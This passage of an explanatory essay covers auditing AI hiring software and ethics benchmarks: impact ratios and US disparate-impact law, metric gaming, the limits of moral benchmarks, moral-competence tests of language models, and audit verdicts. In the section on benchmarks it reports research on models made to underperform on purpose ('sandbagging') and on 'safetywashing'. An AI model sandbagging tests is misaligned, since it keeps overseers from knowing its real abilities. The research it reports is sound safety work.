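The impact ratio also leaves out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, ask whether an auditor should approve an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Both groups are hired at a rate of 50%, so the impact ratio, which New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on, is a perfect 1. They also imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If the company hires men and women at equal rates, it is holding women to a higher standard,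 and a model trained on its decisions will learn to do the same while selecting both groups at equal rates. They propose comparing the applicants and the training data with the wider population. Two of the three researchers work for Eticas.ai, which offers this kind of audit, but the arithmetic in their first example is correct.

In US law, a low ratio begins an inquiry. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with evidence that it relates to the job. A lawsuit over "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, has three steps. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win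 by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe how software toolkits for measuring fairness turned the four-fifths rule into a metric that conflicts with the legal meaning of the terms. An auditor who reports a "disparate impact" of 0.4 has computed a ratio that bears on only the first of these steps.

Officials can also withdraw a threshold they chose, which can change the verdict on a tool whose impact ratio stays at 0.4. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, which would not affect how other agencies apply them. The National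 Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* added that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

### What the auditor still has to decide

The figures in the hiring example show how often the tool selected people from each group and how often it was wrong. Together with the base rates, they also show that no adjustment could make the tool pass all four tests. They do not show which test matters most. Precision may come first when hiring pilots, because selecting unqualified people is dangerous. For places on a training course, wrongly rejecting a qualified person may be the worse mistake.

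Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that the same tool can do more or less harm depending on how people use it. A high-risk score can lead to a longer sentence, but some agencies use such scores to decide who gets extra support. Mökander and colleagues think it would be naive to expect philosophers to settle their disagreements about fairness before anyone builds a system. The auditor can still ask the company to defend the kind of equality it chose.

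Someone must also judge whether the company measured "qualified" well, since every metric in the table except the selection rate depends on that measurement. Chouldechova raises the same problem about COMPAS, where the records do not show everyone who reoffended. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the error rates may be misleading.

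In hiring, the company might count applicants as qualified if they resemble past employees whom managers rated highly. Suppose those managers underrated people from group B, so the company counts 200 of the group's 1,000 applicants as qualified when 300 could do the job. If the tool learned from the same ratings and rejected the 100 whom the company missed, its true positive rate in group B would be 160 out of 300, or 53 per cent. Even with every calculation correct, the auditor's table would still show 80 per cent, because it would include only the 200 applicants counted as qualified.

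What a fairness metric can tell an auditor depends on its validity, meaning whether it measures what its users think it measures. The EEOC Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence that a selection procedure is valid. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance, for instance that high scorers later make fewer errors. A content study shows that the test represents the work, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as patience, that matters for success in the job.

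In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, regards whether a screening device measures what the job requires as the central question under civil rights law. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks employers should have to prove less. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study alone, and argued that aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumptively job-related. That presumption may spare an employer a costly study, but an auditor who accepts it has no evidence that a true positive rate describes good workers.

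### Goodhart's law

A valid metric can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve it, because they change their behaviour and the number no longer tracks what it used to. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people rely on it for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* gives Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." University researchers whose livelihoods depend on publication counts, for example, start to adapt their work to the count.

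*Building less-flawed metrics* traces the idea back further, to the social scientist Campbell, who saw that people exploit the metrics used to judge them. Goodhart had a slightly different concern, that a relationship that held under the old rules may no longer hold under new ones, even if nobody cheats.

The impact ratio is easy to manipulate. The hiring company could encourage another 1,000 unqualified people from group A to apply and then reject them all. Group A's selection rate would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, even though the company hired no one else from group B. Discouraging 500 of group B's unqualified applicants from applying would produce the same ratio by raising that group's selection rate to 40 per cent. The agencies partly anticipated this, since under the Guidelines a small gap can still count as adverse impact if the employer disproportionately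 discouraged one group from applying.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection to the Guidelines is also about incentives. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to even them out. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. The case shows that the incentive is real, but a single case can't show how often employers act on it.

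This problem is acute for AI developers. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that optimising a metric is central to most AI methods, and that too much emphasis on metrics leads to manipulation, gaming and a short-sighted focus. A tool trained to maximise its score will do so by any means its designers left open, whether or not the result is what they wanted.

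More evidence comes from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 publications on benchmark weaknesses from 2014 to 2024. Recurring problems included gaming, misaligned incentives and doubts about whether a test measures the ability it is named after. The stakes are high enough to invite gaming. One estimate put OpenAI's spending on computing power for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, at hundreds of thousands of dollars. This spending doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but it means the score partly reflected the company's budget.

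Researchers cited in the review have shown that developers can program a model to underperform on a test, known as "sandbagging", so an auditor who sees a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can't be sure that the model lacks them. Others found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

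Eriksson and colleagues reviewed publications that criticise benchmarks and mostly excluded those that introduce or simply use them. Their review therefore shows that these failures occur in many fields, but not what proportion of benchmarks fail. A fairness audit faces a similar danger if the vendor knows the metric and threshold in advance. The vendor can tune the tool until the ratio passes on the audit data, and the auditor will then learn little about how the tool will treat future applicants.

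### Inequality that nobody counts

A fairness metric can show an auditor a pattern that individual decisions don't reveal. A rejected applicant from group B can't tell from the rejection letter that the tool selected 20 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, and a recruiter who reads only the shortlist may not notice either. Somebody has to count across all 2,000 applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring study likewise relied on comparing responses to many fictitious CVs, because no single employer's silence would have revealed the pattern. Despite its warnings about metrics, *Building less-flawed metrics* credits them with making evaluation possible and with improvements in medicine, education and business.

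Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that an employer often will not know whether its procedures have had an adverse impact on a group until it carries out a study. The Office counts this against the Guidelines, because such studies bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice.

The same disagreement arose in July 2026, when the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees had counted their workers by sex, race and job category since 1966. The agency argued that it did not need the data to enforce the law and that the burdens outweighed the benefits (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports might encourage stereotyping and discrimination. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency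 would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The EEOC had used the data to set enforcement priorities and inform some of its investigations.

These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not show what a particular screening tool did, but they could show a regulator which companies to look at more closely. To compute an impact ratio, an auditor needs the company's own records of who applied, and the Guidelines call on employers to keep such records by sex, race and ethnic group. The Guidelines also discourage employers from avoiding bad results by keeping no records. If an employer lacks the data and a group is underrepresented in its workforce compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact.

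## Can any measurement show that a system is ethical?

Even if the hiring company kept complete records and its software met whichever fairness test the managers had chosen, an applicant could still ask whether the software was ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can answer this question. They focus on systems that make moral decisions, such as which patient to treat first, but their argument applies to any score offered as proof that a system is ethical.

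### Datasets, metrics and right answers

A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric. To test image recognition, researchers can take ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, and count how often a model's label matches the one in the dataset. The count is informative only if the dataset's labels are the right answers, which researchers call the "ground truth". Some of the most popular datasets contain labelling errors in an average of 3.3 per cent of cases, but anyone who doubts that a photograph shows a zebra can look at it again. A moral benchmark would need a dataset of situations, each labelled with the right thing to do, and LaCroix and Luccioni deny that anyone can supply those labels.

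Some researchers have tried to measure whether a system is ethical by using moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, would sacrifice the one person in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push.

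Philosophers use such cases to bring out disagreements between theories and between intuitions. Dilemmas have no agreed answer, and that is enough to make them useless as test items. LaCroix and Luccioni slightly overstate the point when they say that dilemmas have no right answer by design, since a utilitarian thinks both cases have one.

The Moral Machine, an online game built by researchers at MIT, seemed to offer a way around this problem. It asks players what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Players choose between the young and the old, passengers and pedestrians, or people crossing legally and jaywalkers. A tester could then score a car's software by how closely it matched the players' average choices.

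In *A Category Mistake*, a 2022 post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, LaCroix pointed out that the tester wants to know the ethically correct decision in a situation, but the data record only what most survey respondents say they prefer. Treating that preference as the correct decision derives an "ought" from an "is". The creators presented the experiment as purely descriptive, although some of them later used the data to propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions.

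The confusion could also mislead customers. A carmaker whose software closely matched the survey could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, and people might trust it with their lives as a result. If customers preferred a car that always protects its passengers, the company would have a financial reason to call that policy ethical instead.

### Does a benchmark assume moral facts?

A defender of the benchmark might say that surveys are crude and that a better instrument would come closer to the right answers. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that this assumes moral realism, the view that moral properties exist, so that "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks.

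Other philosophers reject this view. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims don't state facts. Emotivists, for example, think that a person who says "murder is wrong" is expressing a feeling, which can't be true or false. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, because there are no objective moral values. An emotivist could still build a benchmark of people's attitudes, and an error theorist could build one of social conventions, but neither would think that a high score showed a system to be ethical in the realist's sense.

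LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a benchmark could measure morality even if there are no moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, yet a vision system can learn to tell them from horses and zebras, and testers can mark its answers right or wrong. They reply that pictures of unicorns do exist, and that people largely agree on what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, the available data are about preferences or conventions, and a benchmark built on them measures those.

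This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to call a high-scoring system "ethical". But it also means that agreement can take the place of facts. Where people agree about conduct as firmly as they agree about unicorns, an auditor could judge a system against that agreement, provided the auditor stated this standard in the report.

Even if moral realism is true and the right answers are known, the world contains more situations than any dataset can cover, and the rare ones are the most likely to be missing. AI researchers call this the long-tail problem. It matters more in medicine, where a system may seriously harm a patient unlike those in its data, than in chess, where a program may lose a game. Fixing one failure does little to prevent the next. When Google's photo software labelled two African Americans as gorillas, for example, the company simply removed that label from the options.

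Rare cases prevent an auditor from guaranteeing that a system will never breach an ethical standard, but the auditor can still estimate how often it does. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore go too far when they conclude that rare cases make it impossible to benchmark ethics even if moral facts exist. No test of anything covers every case, and engineers still measure failure rates. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds that the hiring software breached the agreed standard in none of them. If the true rate of breaches were one in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. For a company that screens 200,000 people a year, that could still mean nearly 200 breaches a year, and the estimate holds only as long as future applications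 resemble the sample.

The argument about realism has a similar limit. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that realism is contested and that AI researchers shouldn't assume it, but they don't try to show that it is false. It follows that nobody is entitled to present a benchmark score as a measure of ethics. That is a serious conclusion, but it doesn't prove that such a measure is impossible.

### Whose values?

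LaCroix and Luccioni would ask how well a system matches particular values, and whose values they are, rather than how ethical it is. They borrow a model from economics, in which a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent". Problems arise when the agent's objective differs from what the principal wants, or when one of them knows something the other doesn't. There may also be several principals who want different things, and software can serve one well and another badly. For example, the head of recruitment may want a shortlist by Friday, while applicants want someone to read their explanation for a gap in employment.

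An analysis of 100 highly cited machine learning papers found that 87 per cent presented performance as valuable and 79 per cent had authors with ties to companies. Researchers rarely state their values openly in papers, so readers may take a high benchmark score for a neutral fact when it reflects what a particular group of researchers chose to reward.

An auditor who talks about values has to say which values they are using as a standard and whose they are. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the values are good. If a company cared only about speed, its software could be perfectly aligned with its values. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that someone still has to do the difficult work of determining which values are appropriate.

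### Three claims a verdict can make

An auditor's verdict on the hiring software could make any of these claims:

- The software is ethical, without qualification.
- The software meets a stated baseline, such as a rule that a recruiter must read every application within three points of the cutoff.
- The software does something that no reasonable party would permit, such as rejecting everyone who belongs to a particular religion.

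LaCroix and Luccioni's argument fully applies to the unqualified claim that the software is ethical. Careful auditors don't make this claim, and the researchers who defined ethics-based audits chose the term partly to avoid suggesting it. But a company can easily imply it by printing "passed an ethics audit" on a brochure without mentioning the baseline.

A measurement can still show whether a system meets a stated baseline, because the rule determines the right answer. For example, checking whether a recruiter read an application doesn't require a theory of moral facts. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) draw much the same lesson from an earlier version of LaCroix and Luccioni's paper. They write that ethical benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values and contexts.

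The claim that an act is intolerable is harder to classify. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that moral evaluation should give up on ground truth except in "extreme cases". A utilitarian, a Kantian and an emotivist can all refuse to tolerate software that rejects people for their religion, without first agreeing on what morality is. But saying that no reasonable person would tolerate the practice is itself a moral judgement, because it classes anyone who defends the practice as unreasonable. Reasonable people will also dispute the list of intolerable acts more often as an auditor adds to it.

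An auditor can also prove a breach more easily than rule one out. One confirmed case of religious discrimination is enough to fail the software, but no number of clean tests shows that it will never discriminate. Even software that never did anything intolerable might not be good. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Lazar gives the example of a person whose morality rests entirely on selfish non-interference, a view that may be reasonable but still unpleasant. Lazar doubts that being reasonable would be enough for AI systems much more powerful than today's.

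### Can a fair procedure supply the standard?

People often settle on rules without agreeing about moral facts. If applicants, recruiters and engineers worked out a standard for hiring software under fair conditions, their agreement could justify holding the company to it, whether or not moral realism is true. Snoswell and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who similarly argued that reasonable people in a society can disagree about morality and still aim to cooperate on terms that others could accept.

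One difficulty is turning many opinions into a single standard. Snoswell and colleagues warn that different methods of combining judgements give different results, and that the combined judgements may contradict one another. Suppose three people vote on whether the company should withdraw its software because of how it treats applicants who have been caring for relatives.

| | Does the software put carers at a disadvantage? | Should a company withdraw any software that does so? | Should this company withdraw its software? |
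|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiter | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The panel must drop the software if it votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but keeps it if it votes directly on the conclusion. The outcome therefore depends on which method somebody chooses before the vote.

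A critic can therefore object that the procedure only moves the moral decision to an earlier stage. Somebody still has to decide who sits on the panel, how it votes and what makes the conditions fair. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly write that even if utilitarianism were the correct theory, one would have to ask whose utility counts.

These are moral decisions, as the critic says, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. The panel can publish its membership, its voting method and the dissenters' reasons, and anyone can challenge them. An auditor can then report whether the software meets the panel's standard without claiming that the standard is correct. This doesn't help people who had no seat on the panel, and in hiring those people could easily be the applicants.

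### Early moral tests of language models

Most researchers who test the morals of language models still use answer keys. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 such studies published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a judgement fell within the range of what is morally acceptable.

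ETHICS, a dataset introduced in 2021, is one widely cited answer key. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of its three categories based on moral theories. In the utilitarian category, a model must pick the more pleasant of two scenarios, although only some utilitarians think that pleasure is all that matters. The philosophers disagreed with the crowdworkers' label on 19 per cent of these pairs and judged that 17 per cent needed more context. In the category on duties and rules, 18 per cent of the prompts did not test ethics, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

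The 19 per cent is a rate of disagreement, not of proven error, because two philosophers' opinions about pleasantness aren't ground truth either. The figure for questions about physical impossibility deserves more weight, because such questions are a bad test of ethics whichever moral theory is correct.

Delphi, another project from 2021, gave a short moral judgement of any situation a user typed in. For example, it labelled killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save your child as okay. Its developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reported people's moral views without endorsing them. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) replied in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a machine that tells users what is wrong is prescribing, even if its developers don't intend it to.

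They also criticized the data. All the source datasets took at least some of their situations from Reddit, and most annotators identified as white and American, where that information was available. The examples mixed morality with other considerations. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" about both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee, presumably for religious reasons in the first case and health reasons in the second.

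Talat and colleagues objected mainly to averaging moral opinions. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very close, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox, but an average of moral opinions only reproduces what most people happen to think. They mention prejudice against Roma people, which the majority shares in some parts of Europe. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against the accepted view, and people have no way to argue with a model trained on average opinion.

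Chun and Elkins (2024), in *Informed AI Regulation*, described their study of eight language models as an ethics-based audit. They ran it in 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models, but its design is instructive. They said they aimed to identify and communicate the values embedded in each model, not to grade it. They gave the models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a business to pay for surgery his daughter needs. Each model had to list the relevant factors, weight them and then decide.

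They ranked the models anyway. They judged GPT-4's moral reasoning the most robust and said they based this on its depth and detail, not on a view of what is ethically responsible. But a preference for detail isn't neutral. Someone who thinks a decent person dismisses the robbery at once would not give extra credit for a longer list of reasons in its favour.

Some of their conclusions about embedded values are also shaky. After the first round, they reworded several dilemmas to make the models disagree more, so the pattern of agreement partly reflects their wording. They reported strong unanimity that a soldier should follow a possibly illegal order, and warned of "authoritarian tendencies". But in the final round, GPT-4 favoured obeying with only 51 per cent confidence. Google's Bard and the larger Falcon model put it at 50 per cent and gave no decision, while the smaller Falcon model refused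 to answer.

Another of their observations holds up better. Bard gave the reasons for the robbery a total of 20 points and the reasons against it 30, then declared the two sides evenly balanced. An auditor can fault this inconsistency without having any opinion about robbery.

### Moral competence and good-looking answers

Researchers have more recently tried to find out whether a model's answers depend on the right considerations. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Some philosophers reserve the word "competence" for beings capable of motivation,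 responsibility and concern for others, a standard that current models don't meet, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The *Nature* proposal needs only the weaker sense of the word.

Joshua May, one of its authors, explained the difficulty to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Models have in effect memorised the standard moral test questions along with the experts' commentary, so testers need cases that the models haven't seen. They should also vary each case in ways that matter and ways that don't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model would change its answer if told about the party, but not if told that the lie happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The proposal includes no such test for moral differences between cultures, and suggests an international effort to develop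 evaluations for particular cultures.

Other researchers score the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed criteria, written by philosophers, for a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas. A typical criterion is whether the answer identifies everyone the decision affects. Models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that much of the shortfall came from the test. They asked the models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done, and three leading models captured between 83.6 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those sets raised the models' scores for the same answers by an average of 18.4 points. An auditor who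 had set a pass mark of 80 per cent might have failed a model under the original criteria and passed it under the rewritten ones.

However, a small, older model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the leading models, even though its own analyses of the same dilemmas scored only 54.4 per cent. A high score on a task that barely separates weak models from strong ones is poor evidence of good judgement. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing criteria shows what a model knows, and that organising an analysis is a different ability.

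Results also go out of date quickly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticized most tests for using tidy scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. Lazar, who worked on that study, recalls that models did worse relative to people when the researchers buried the moral features in irrelevant detail, though the study had only twelve cases. A year later, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reported that irrelevant detail changed how many features eight models listed but had much less effect on their moral content.

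A model can notice the right features in a single case and still treat similar cases differently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test for this without marking any decision in a genuine dilemma as correct. In one of their three scenarios, a monitoring agent detects a leak at an industrial plant. Its instructions say to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. Since both choices are defensible, the researchers check four properties of the agent's behaviour:

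- Stability: rewording the scenario should not change the decision.
- Monotonicity: as the possible harm increases, the agent may change its decision once but should not switch back and forth.
- Decisiveness: repeated runs should not split like coin tosses.
- Pareto viability: if everyone involved prefers one option and every authority permits it, the agent should not choose the other.

The researchers tested nine leading models on the dilemma, using five wordings at five levels of harm and running each combination 100 times. When an agent intervenes about half the time, chance typically moves the rate by about five percentage points in 100 runs, so the researchers subtracted this noise from their measure of stability. The largest difference between two wordings at the same level of harm was 99 percentage points, in one of the scenarios. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios.

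This is about as close as a tester can get to a failing verdict without a moral answer key. It still depends on some moral judgement, because someone has to decide which changes to a scenario are irrelevant, and the researchers describe the Pareto condition as a normative commitment. Three scenarios are also weak evidence for their conclusion that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. A pass would prove even less, because an agent that never acted to stop a leak would be stable, monotonic and decisive, and would fail only where everyone had agreed that it should act.

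Lazar's group found a milder form of the same weakness. It wrote series of seven statements in which something important, such as the size of a benefit, increased at each step, then asked models to choose between these statements and others. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the stakes rise. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this test, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Lazar considers moral reasoning about single written cases "either solved or solvable", and sees coherence across cases as the harder problem.

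A model may also reason well without acting on that reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues write that models' understanding of morality is far better than their behaviour, and none of the 69 studies they reviewed checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones behind its verdict. A language model could write a good essay on fairness to carers and still mark down their CVs, so an auditor of hiring software would have to test the scores the software gives to real applications.

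## How do auditors turn findings into a verdict?

Suppose an auditor tests the hiring software on real applications and gives it 5 out of 5 each for accuracy, privacy and transparency, but 1 for non-discrimination. The average is 4, which looks like a comfortable pass, but an applicant from the group that the software marks down would call it a clear fail. To reach a verdict, somebody has to decide how to combine the scores and where to set the threshold. Those choices are hard enough that some people would rather do without a verdict, so its supporters need a good reason for wanting one.

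### The case for verdicts

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits companies.

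For Bovens, accountability requires consequences; without them, the actor is only providing information. Publishing documents is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards. By this definition, a hiring company that commissions an audit, holds a thoughtful workshop on the findings and files the report has not accounted to anyone.

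Somebody must therefore be able to judge the company, but it need not be the auditor. Bovens notes that many public audit offices can expose waste but cannot enforce a remedy, which they leave to parliament. An auditor of hiring software could likewise supply the evidence and let a regulator judge. But applicants, journalists and small buyers can rarely work through hundreds of pages of test results, so they depend on the auditor to tell them whether a problem is serious.

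Buyers and regulators also need results they can compare, which a set of open questions can't provide. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a German-led proposal for an ethics label, describes how purchasing departments could filter a product catalogue by ethics rating and how regulators could demand a minimum rating for risky uses.

An audit that can never end in "fail" is easy to ignore. A company that receives a list of questions can answer the comfortable ones and postpone the rest. A written "fail" is harder to ignore because a customer or a court may later ask what the company did about it. Some laws require a formal opinion from an independent auditor.

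### What happened when researchers named companies

The best-known evidence that published results can change companies' behaviour concerns face-analysis software. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which classify photographed faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include enough women and enough people with darker skin. In early 2018, about seven weeks after sending the companies an anonymised version of the results, they published each program's error rates under the company's name.

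Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group the programs had misclassified most often. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not achieved the improvement by making the programs less accurate for everyone else.

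The researchers also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
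| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their programs may have been improving as well. Five companies are also too few to prove that the publicity caused the difference. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit probably influenced them.

The companies improved at the task the researchers had measured. A later US government study tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

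Gender Shades is weaker support for verdicts than it first appears, because it reported scores without setting a pass mark. It showed that companies can find it hard to ignore comparable scores published under their names. Readers had little need for a threshold to judge a gap of 34 points, and the press coverage was itself a consequence in Bovens's sense. Most audits find smaller gaps. If the gap had been four points, readers would have needed someone to tell them whether that was bad.

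### Scoring a system against people's interests

Brown and colleagues designed their audit to identify serious problems without adding up all the findings. The auditor first lists the people the system affects and the interests they have at stake, dividing a group when its members face different risks. For instance, students of colour may need a separate entry in addition to the one for students in general.

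Next, the auditor scores the system on 13 metrics in five categories: bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts (such as the potential for misuse), and security and access. "Metric" is a broad term here, since one metric is whether the same input gives the same output twice and another is whether people know the system is in use.

The auditor then connects the two lists with a "relevancy matrix". For each pair of metric and interest, the auditor asks how much a poor performance on the metric could threaten the interest. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary software that grades essays, using two metrics and two of the students' interests:

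| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Students' privacy depends a great deal on whether they know what happens to their essays and consent to it, while giving poorer students lower grades does little harm to their privacy. Transparency about data also matters somewhat for discrimination, because the vendor might use the essays to update the software, which could compound an existing bias.

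The auditor then adds the software's test results to the matrix, writing each as a pair with the metric's score first and its relevance second. Suppose the software does well on societal bias and badly on transparency about data. For privacy, transparency about data gets (low, high), which the auditor flags because the score is bad and the metric matters. For non-discrimination, societal bias gets (high, high), which is good, and transparency about data gets (low, medium), which is less urgent. If the tests had shown instead that the software marked poorer students down, the auditor would have flagged non-discrimination.

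A regulator could turn this into a verdict with one rule, that any (low, high) pair on an interest it protects is a fail.

Keeping the two ratings apart lets different teams work on them and lets auditors reuse the relevance ratings for other software with the same use. In a blog post about the article, Brown and colleagues add that the separation forces an auditor to consider each stakeholder explicitly.

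The separation isn't complete. Rating the potential for misuse requires thinking about whom the misuse would hurt, and Brown and colleagues concede that their direct-impact metrics don't fit the scheme neatly. A widespread problem can also go unflagged. If poor transparency about data has medium relevance for students, parents, teachers and the school, the auditor records four (low, medium) pairs and no flag.

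### An ethics label

The AI Ethics Impact Group modeled its proposed label on the energy label used for refrigerators. The label would give a system separate grades from A to G for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability, but no overall grade. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that co-led the group, says the label is not "a simple yes/no seal of quality".

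To arrive at a letter, assessors work down from the value to things they can observe. For transparency, the steps might be:

- Value: transparency.
- Criterion: the company discloses where its data came from.
- Indicator: is the data's origin documented?
- Observables: a ladder of possible answers, from a complete log of all training and operating data down to no log at all.

The group illustrates the difficulty with a lake. Suppose everyone wants the lake to be sustainable and agrees that this requires good water quality. People who drink the water want low phosphate levels, while people who fish there want higher levels, which are better for the fish. Both sides can accept the same phosphate reading but disagree about whether it indicates good water quality.

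The AI Ethics Impact Group holds that nobody can deduce the criteria from the value, or the indicators from the criteria, so people have to argue for their choices at each level. The final letter grade depends on all of these choices, even though it looks like a measurement.

The label describes a system regardless of its use. Software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend would get the same letters whether a parole board used it to refuse release or a social worker used it to plan support. A regulator therefore has to classify the use separately, according to how severe the harm could be and how much people depend on the decision. The classes run from 0, where ethics needs no special attention, to 4, where nobody should use an automated decision system. A C for transparency could be good enough in a factory but unacceptable in a hospital. The group has assessors award the grades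 and lets regulators and users decide what is acceptable.

### A checklist for EU law

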